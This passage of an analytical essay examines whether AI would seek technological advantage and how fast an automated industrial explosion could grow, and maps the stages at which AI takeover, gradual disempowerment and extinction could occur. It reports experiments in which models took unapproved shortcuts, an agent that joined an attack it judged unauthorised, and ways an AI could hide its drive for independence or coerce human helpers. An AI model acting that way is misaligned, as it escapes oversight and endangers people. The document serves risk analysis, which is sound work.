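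Thorstad replies that we learn little about the real agent from the swapped ones. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers gives a man who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have been that man, because his upbringing and judgement shaped his values. Similarly, even if better technology would serve nine in ten conceivable goals, it doesn't follow that nine in ten trained AIs would seek it, because developers don't pick goals at random.

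He makes the point again with Dreamland, an invented network of many harmless states where an agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents would go there, since it offers the most options. If so, developers have an easy way to make an AI harmless. But if a sensible agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, the number of states is not a good guide to its choices.

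This gap in the argument isn't evidence that AIs will leave technology alone. Thorstad offers a little evidence about motives. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. But an answer in conversation is weaker evidence than an action. The July agent, for example, thought the attack on Hugging Face was unauthorised and then joined it.

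### Observations that would count against technological perfection

Most existing experiments do not test for this goal. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, experimenters often measure power-seeking by whether a model escapes human control or beats people by illegitimate means. The 76 test questions in InstrumentalEval cover avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deception. A model could score zero on all six and still look for better technology whenever it had the chance.

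Results on that test also depend on the stage of a model's training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) ran it on a small open model, OLMo-3, at 16 points in its training. The later part of that training rewarded answers that a program could check. The share of responses with the suspect reasoning was 25% at the first point, rose to 46% early in that later part, and was 12% in the finished model. The scores came from an AI judge, and a second judge agreed with it only 55% of the time near the peak. Alparslan and colleagues add that a positive score shows that such reasoning appeared in the output but does not establish that the model has a matching goal.

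*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is a better template. It tests ten models on seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent has to keep a cloud service from slowing down as its budget runs out. It can ask for an extension, or move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The study changes one condition at a time, including whether the rules allow the shortcut and whether it is useful.

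The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. When the rules allowed the shortcut, they took it about 8% of the time if it was useful and about 0.5% if it was useless. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210, while telling the model that the task was critical had no effect. The models therefore responded to how useful the shortcut was, as agents that reason about means and ends should. However, two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that this behaviour does not by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. Every shortcut also used something that already existed, such as another team's money or a more privileged account.

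The same design would work for the test in which an agent has a slow program and could license a faster one. Researchers could run it with twenty different final goals, allow enough time for an improvement to be worthwhile, and make speed useless in half the runs. If technological perfection is a convergent goal, agents should write or license a faster program for most of the goals when speed is useful, and rarely when it is useless.

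The claim would be weaker if agents that could work out the gain from a faster program still kept the slow one for most of the goals. It would also be weaker if they improved the program just as often when speed was useless, because that would suggest a habit from training. The goals have to vary, because agents that sought faster software only when their task was programming would just be good programmers.

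*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) gives a reason to check whether a model is acting from habit. It reports 54 experiments in which six models could repeatedly change themselves under different instructions, some aimed at improvement and others at happiness or freedom. Whether and when a model stopped depended mostly on which model it was and much less on its instructions. Claude models told to improve themselves behaved more like Claude models told to be happy than like GPT-4o told to improve itself. If each model had been weighing the benefits for its goal, the goal would probably have mattered more. The paper notes that unknown default settings at each company may also have played a part.

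Invention without a purpose could cause a false alarm. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted, and 7 of the 18 runs turned into organised projects. In one, OpenAI's o3 designed a new version of an algorithm based on the scent trails of ants, adding a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes. It wrote a test program but could not run it. The project was self-directed, but the instructions had described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration", it had nothing to buy or steal, and the algorithm served no further goal, so the project does not show an agent seeking more efficient ways to get what it wants.

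Bostrom's argument also implies a trend that researchers could check. If more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise what would help them, as he says, then other things being equal, agents should seek useful technology more reliably as they become more capable. A flat or falling trend over several generations of models would count against the claim, even if each model's result could be explained individually. Tests would have to use technology that the agents are allowed to acquire, since more capable models might also be better at following rules against acquiring it.

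### Watching the infrastructure

People who do not know an AI's goals can still observe how much it depends on them. Cotra suggested in January 2026 that if Claude Opus 4.7 tried to take over the world that summer, it would be trying to become more self-sufficient, and people could look for signs of that. She added that an AI might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it needed, perhaps in secret.

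Cotra and Lee, whose forecasts for self-sufficient AI are decades apart, largely agree on what to measure over the next few years. The most direct marker is the number of people needed to keep AI systems running. Cotra says that whether this number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000 matters a great deal for judging the risk of a takeover.

Cotra would also track the automation of chip and power production, starting with a survey of how much of the physical work at TSMC and in power plants machines already do. If machines did not take over more of this work by any method, she would conclude that progress was slower than she expects. She wants one graph of how fast robot hands are improving and another of how many humanoid robots factories make. She would also watch tests of general-purpose robot control software, and if they showed no progress for two years, she would forecast a later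 date for the robot route.

Lee cares most about the number of humanoid robots, their abilities, their cost and how easily people can repair them. He accepts that strength in one of these can make up for weakness in another. Cheap, reliable robots with poor hands might do most jobs if engineers redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. A rapid rise in the number of robots would therefore persuade him that he was wrong, even if the robots were unimpressive.

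Lee calls humanoids the canary in the coal mine, because he expects specialised machines to keep needing a person beside them. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people still had an essential role. Cotra, by contrast, thinks specialised machines could account for much of the reduction in the human workforce, though she grants that the last part of it might require humanoids or something more exotic.

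None of these markers would give much warning if an AI invented technology that bypassed human industry. An AI that went straight to tiny self-copying machines might have little use for humanoid robots or more chip plants until late. Robot production could stay flat while a few laboratories filled unusual orders.

A rise in the markers would also be hard to interpret, because companies want all these things for profit, including robots that cost less and break less often and chip plants that run at night without staff. Suppose observers give chip plants an 80% chance of becoming much more automated if no AI has aims of its own, and an 85% chance if one does. If they first thought such an AI was 50% likely to exist, seeing the automation would raise that to less than 52%.

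Decisions that cost the owner money would be more informative. Suppose an AI manages a chip plant whose repair crew costs $5 million a year. If robots could do the work for $4 million a year, any manager would buy them. If they cost $7 million, buying them would lose the shareholders $2 million a year, but an AI that wanted to stop depending on people might do it anyway. A human manager might also pay extra if skilled staff were hard to find, so one such decision would prove little. The same choice in dozens of plants with no staff shortage would need another explanation.

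To notice the pattern, an observer would have to compare the accounts of many companies, including the cheaper options they turned down. Even then, an AI that wanted independence might leave no such pattern. If companies race to automate, as Cotra expects, the AI could recommend the cheapest robots each time and wait.

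## How the choice moves the dangers in time

An AI that left automation to companies might have to wait a few years or several decades before it could do without people, depending on how fast robots and factories multiplied. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and Rose Hadshar estimated that speed in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect physical production to grow faster and faster once AI can do people's mental work. In their forecast, people first work under AI direction, then robot factories replace the people, and finally very small machines replace the robots. Some dangers of advanced AI could arrive before this growth starts, while others could arrive only after most of it has happened.

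Davidson and Hadshar expect AI itself to improve first, because software improves faster than machinery. They estimate that the algorithms behind AI double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, the independent researcher Carl Shulman also argued that a better program immediately makes every processor its owner already has more useful, whereas a new chip design takes months to yield its first chips and doesn't improve the old ones. He therefore expects software to advance faster than chips, energy and robots.

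### From directed workers to nanotechnology

While people still do the physical work, AI can plan and direct it. Davidson and Hadshar think the best manual workers produce perhaps two to six times as much as average ones, and that AI direction could bring most workers close to the best. Badly run firms could also catch up with well-run ones, and office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could move to physical work. They estimate that these gains together could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.

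People can only work so efficiently, so further demand for labour would then lead to investment in robots, which workers directed by AI would help to build. Once robots can do every physical job, including mining and making robots, their number no longer depends on the number of human workers. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, but Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that it could double about once a year with today's physical technology and plenty of AI labour.

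The doublings would then speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. If a robot takes half as much effort to make, the same factories turn out twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar guess that the effort per robot would halve after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose it halves after every three. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. After five and a quarter years there are 512 times as many robots, and on paper all later doublings would fit into another nine months. If the effort halved after every five doublings instead, all the doublings would fit into ten years rather than six. Physical limits would stop the growth well before then.

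Smaller machines could get past the limits of large ones. A small object has more surface area for its mass, so it can take in materials faster. Populations of some bacteria can double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar infer that nanotechnology might eventually double in days. The robot factories would supply the laboratories and equipment for developing it.

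Some readers doubted that the stages would come in this order, because a superintelligence that could develop nanotechnology in one laboratory in a few days would have little use for large robots. The failed work on diamond surfaces suggests that one laboratory would not be enough, at least for an AI that still needed many experiments. In that case, the robots would probably come first.

### Checking the yearly doubling

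Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure by a different method. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from every other in 2017. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. The tables make it possible to calculate how fast steelworks, machine shops and power stations could build more of themselves if nobody had to staff them. If $100 of factories and robots could make $60 of new ones in a year, and every new one went straight to work, the stock would double in about 14 months.

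Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. More factories would be little use without more workers, a limit that robots would remove cheaply. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder supposes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. He estimates an industrial doubling time of 1.2 years, allowing for slow construction, more expensive mining and a switch away from fossil fuels, and assuming plants run as hard as in wartime. If robots and the computing they need cost ten times as much, the doubling time would rise only to 2.1 years.

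The economy would first have to shift toward making machinery, which is about 1% of American output today and would be about 17% in the economy that grows fastest. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this shift and finds that energy production would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. So even after AI could do all the work, growth would at first be slower than the yearly doubling Davidson and Hadshar describe.

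Binder's figures also count against a tenfold rise from better-directed workers. Even a well-directed crew can't make a furnace melt steel faster than its design allows. In his model, running every American plant on a wartime schedule raises the possible growth rate by only about 40%. So most of a tenfold rise would need new machines and buildings, which the workers would have to make first.

An owner who started small would not be far behind. In a simplified version of the model, investors who put 13% of national output into self-copying industry double the whole economy's output in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. Investing 130 times as much saves only about seven years because the industry grows exponentially. An AI that controlled one large company might therefore be only a few years behind one that controlled a government, provided nobody interfered.

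### Converting car plants

Somebody has to build the first generation of robots, and in his 2023 interview Shulman suggested converting the car industry to do it. Car plants are a natural choice because, as Binder notes, a humanoid robot uses much the same materials and parts as a car, such as metal, motors, batteries and sensors. *Would you take a job making humanoid robots for an AGI?*, a LessWrong post about the interview, highlights Shulman's suggestion and his point that human workers would become more valuable for manual work than for thinking.

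If a car weighs 1.5 tonnes and a robot 75 kilograms, plants that make 5 million cars a year could make 100 million robots of the same total weight. This estimate is generous, because a robot has far more joints and sensors per kilogram, and Tesla had to clear out its old vehicle line at Fremont before it could start making robots there. According to an Epoch AI analysis of component suppliers that Binder cites, production of 5–15 million humanoids a year is plausible by 2030 if demand jumps.

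Binder also let his model demolish or repurpose existing buildings and machines. Even when it could recover an unrealistically large share of their value, energy output grew at most a few months sooner. Most existing industrial equipment makes things that people need, and much of the surplus is housing, which is no use for building factories.

This does not refute Shulman, because the supply of robots doesn't limit growth in Binder's model. If plants run around the clock and new ones open without delay, the number of robots in the model rises from almost none to more than 20 million in about four years, while energy output only quadruples. Converted car plants might supply the first robots sooner, but the time needed to build power stations and metal works would still limit growth. Conversion may not save much time, since Tesla built a new factory in Shanghai in 168 days.

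### A power supply that doubles in weeks

This economy would grow more slowly if it switched from fossil fuels to solar panels. Energy payback time is how long a power system must run to produce the energy used to make it. A panel that took 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. If all that energy went into making more panels, their number could double about every seven days. Today's large solar installations have a payback time of about a year.

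In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how far a robot economy could reduce this. Its solar panels would need to last only a year instead of 25, because there would soon be many more of them. His panel is a thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground. Two very thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, produce the electricity. Batteries made mostly from iron ore store some of it for the night.

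With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system generates as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. The smelters and factories that make it also take energy to build, and materials take time to process, so Binder puts the doubling time at about 16 days. The doubling time for his four designs stays between about ten days and a month, even if every step in the supply chain adds up to twelve days of delay.

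These numbers cover energy alone. Binder thinks that robots and computer chips, which have much longer supply chains, could hold growth back further. The design also relies on perovskite cells that nobody makes on a large scale, and on a battery catalyst that would have to last a year but that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Still, while automating existing methods gives a doubling time of a year or more, the design suggests that engineering advances based on known physics could reduce that to weeks, at least for electricity.

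### What could slow it down

The person who shared Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said "very little about its likelihood." Governments might forbid one, though Binder and Shulman both answer that a ban would have to hold everywhere to work. In 80,000 Hours' 2024 interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman imagines the United States holding back while the United Arab Emirates allows construction and multiplies its income a hundredfold. Other countries would then be under pressure to relax their rules.

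Their answer depends on the permissive country being able to get what it needs. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and Shulman notes that the United States and some of its partners already restrict exports of them. Those suppliers could delay a newcomer for years, though perhaps not forever. Binder accepts that regulation will slow things down.

Raw materials look like a weaker objection. Mining is only about 1% of output, and Binder finds that turning to poorer metal ores as the economy grows would lower the growth rate by less than 3%. Oil is the exception, since cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown a few times over. His solar design would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine before it supplied 100 terawatts, five to six times what the world uses now. Iodine can also be extracted from seawater at a higher cost, and other designs might not need caesium.

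Construction delays matter more. If a new building took an average of two years to come into use after its owner paid for it, the doubling time in Binder's model would rise from about 10 months to 17. But Binder assumes that robots already do all the work, so he leaves out the years it could take to develop and approve them. Lee expects development and approval to cause most of the delay, and points out that Waymo's driverless taxis now work but will still take years to spread. Even if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before more workers were needed.

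The comparison with fast-breeding organisms is the weakest part of the timetable. Fruit flies multiply quickly because something else has already made their food, so the industrial equivalent is a factory that receives finished components. Algae live on light and simple chemicals, but Binder points out that they cannot generate electricity, hold a large structure together or send energy over long distances. Critics have also made the opposite objection, that an engineered machine might multiply faster than any animal because evolution did not search for the fastest possible one. Binder's calculation, which doesn't depend on organisms, suggests that even nanotechnology would take weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and send it across a country. He cannot rule out a doubling time of several days if it did all its work on site.

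### Matching dangers to stages

| Danger | What it needs | Earliest point | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and intrusion | Software, accounts, stolen passwords | Already possible | Refunds, repairs, shutting the AI down |
| Help for a human power-seeker | Capable AI and an organisation to use it | Before the growth starts | Removing that person while others can still resist |
| Loss of control through dependence | AI and robots that replace most workers | While robots replace directed workers | Retraining people, over many years |
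| Takeover with a few thousand helpers | Robots that do nearly all physical work | Late in the spread of robot factories | Refusal by the helpers |
| Extinction as an AI's choice | An AI that can do without people | Complete robot industry, or nanotechnology | Nothing |

Fraud and intrusion do not depend on Davidson and Hadshar's timeline. The spies who used Claude and the agents that attacked Hugging Face relied on existing computers and mostly existing tools. An AI could also influence voters or officials through ordinary messages. Better AI would make all of this more effective, even without new robots.

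People who want power for themselves could benefit just as early. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by AI. A party leader or general already has institutions that obey orders, and AI could supply the planning, surveillance and propaganda. This danger doesn't require the AI to have goals of its own, although a misaligned AI might gain access to an army by advising its commander.

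An early lead would grow with industry. According to Binder, an economy that doubles every year and starts two years ahead of its rival would have four times the rival's production. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might do better at industrial growth than at developing AI, and whether twice a rival's output could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, enough to dominate the rival militarily. An early lead gained with existing factories could therefore decide who gets to invent the later weapons.

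### Losing control through dependence

People could lose control without a takeover or any new invention. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued this in a 2025 paper on what they call gradual disempowerment. People influence the economy, culture and governments partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need their work and cooperation. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken, even if no AI plans to take control.

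Binder applies similar reasoning to governments, which have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and he warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate." On the way there, companies and ministries would adopt AI for ordinary reasons, such as cutting costs or keeping up with a rival that already had.

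Shulman is less worried, at least about poverty. Some governments already spend half of national output. If output grew a hundredfold and they kept redistributing the same share, nearly everybody would be rich. But he says this depends on citizens keeping some political influence or rulers choosing to keep paying, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this condition would hold. People could also be rich but powerless if someone else decided every year whether the payments continued.

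Cotra's milestones on Planned Obsolescence help show when influence would pass from people to machines. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines could just barely keep producing something if all the people left. It reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing the people, so that a software failure threatens the owner more than a strike does. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. By the time AI reaches supremacy in chips, power and everything else that keeps it running, Cotra expects every country to depend on a fully automated military, and she thinks AI systems could then trivially take over if they wanted to. They would not have to invent a weapon, because governments would already have given them control of existing ones.

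Every step towards that point looks easy to reverse. A chip maker that dismissed its technicians last year could rehire most of them. After 20 years, hardly anybody would remember how to do the work. The company would have to train new people from textbooks, without much of the know-how that was never written down, while its competitors went on using machines. Dependence that began with existing tools could therefore end up harder to undo than a sudden theft.

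### A few thousand helpers

Cotra described a case between today's workforce and an AI that needs nobody, in which a few thousand willing or coerced people do what robots cannot. If AI directed human labour, that case would come closer, because workers would get used to taking instructions from a machine and the AI would need fewer of them. Suppose the supply chain behind AI takes 30 million workers today. If direction made each of them five times as productive, 6 million would be enough. To bring the number down to 3,000, robots would then have to do 99.95% of the work instead of 99.99%.

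This still requires a lot of automation, and Lee's objection that the work is scattered around the world fully applies. The takeover would therefore come late in the spread of robot factories, but possibly years before the last human job disappeared. It would need no new science beyond what makes the robots work.

An AI that relied on a small group of human helpers would give them unusual power. If 30 million people keep the machines running, one person's refusal has little effect, but word of what is happening will probably get out. Three thousand people in guarded compounds are easier to watch, threaten and reward. But if each looks after a different essential machine, a few dozen refusals could stop production. The AI would therefore have good reason to replace them with robots as soon as it could.

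### Extinction

An AI that wanted to survive would have to be able to do without people before it killed everybody. Robots could make that possible through the ordinary spread of automation, though Cotra and Lee disagree by four decades about its timing. New technology could make it possible sooner. While the AI still relied on a few thousand helpers, it might kill everybody else, but RAND estimates that the helpers would be enough to revive the species if they could escape the AI.

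An AI could cause human extinction through construction alone, without choosing to. Binder calculates the materials needed for solar power on all the Earth's land, which would supply about 6,000 terawatts, compared with the 18 the world uses today. Growing from 18 to 6,000 terawatts takes between eight and nine doublings, which would last more than eight years at one doubling a year, or a little over four months at one every 16 days. Panels would cover the farmland long before the end. Growth would slow as good sites and some minerals ran out, and the AI would need enough power to ignore the owners of the land, but it would not need a motive for killing anyone. The outcome would depend on whether anybody could make it stop, and with a doubling time of 16 days they would have very little time to try.

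### Earlier and reversible, or later and sudden

Some of these cases, such as stolen money and a machine that copies itself, suggest that an AI that uses existing technology does harm earlier but in ways people can undo, while one that invents does harm later and more suddenly. Several of the other cases don't fit this pattern.

A disease made with existing laboratory methods could spread early and irreversibly. Economic dependence also starts early and becomes hard to reverse. Some inventions need no new equipment and can come quickly too. The agents in the July attack found previously unknown software flaws within days, though a company can usually repair such a flaw once it knows about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. So inventions in software could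 cause trouble years before inventions in manufacturing.

The rule works better for machinery. A plan that needs new physical equipment has to wait until somebody builds it, which gives people time to notice. How sudden the harm is depends mostly on how fast the machines multiply. If an AI controls an industry 1% as large as the rest of the economy, and the rest does not grow, the industry has to double between six and seven times to catch up.

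| Doubling time | Example | Time to grow from 1% to equal size | Growth during a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Automated factories using known methods | 6.6 years | 1.2 times |
| 16 days | Binder's solar design | 3.5 months | About 50 times |
| 3 days | Nanotechnology as fast as fruit flies | 20 days | More than the Earth could support |

If a parliament took three months to pass an emergency law, automated factories would grow little in that time, but an industry built on the solar design might grow from 1% of the economy to half. Shulman similarly argues that if governments want to know where the world's AI chips are so that they can intervene later, they must set up the registers and treaties years in advance, because by the time they intervene AI might be improving every month.

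Speed may also make decisions worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of technology arriving in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours. They quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations and believed the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

Using existing technology also lets an AI invent new technology sooner. In the earlier example of 500 rounds of research, faster laboratories cut the development time for fast-thinking AIs from 29 years to ten. An AI can buy or hire many such laboratories if it has money and a company to act for it, and it could get both by running an ordinary business. Existing factories can also make the inventions. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* notes that AI could design better chips for chip makers to produce without more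 factories.

An AI that spent several years acquiring laboratories, suppliers and legal owners might therefore reach new manufacturing technology well before one that began developing it in secret on the first day. Selling a laboratory or closing an account is easy at that stage, and the AI would lose more than the purchase price, because every later round of research would take longer.
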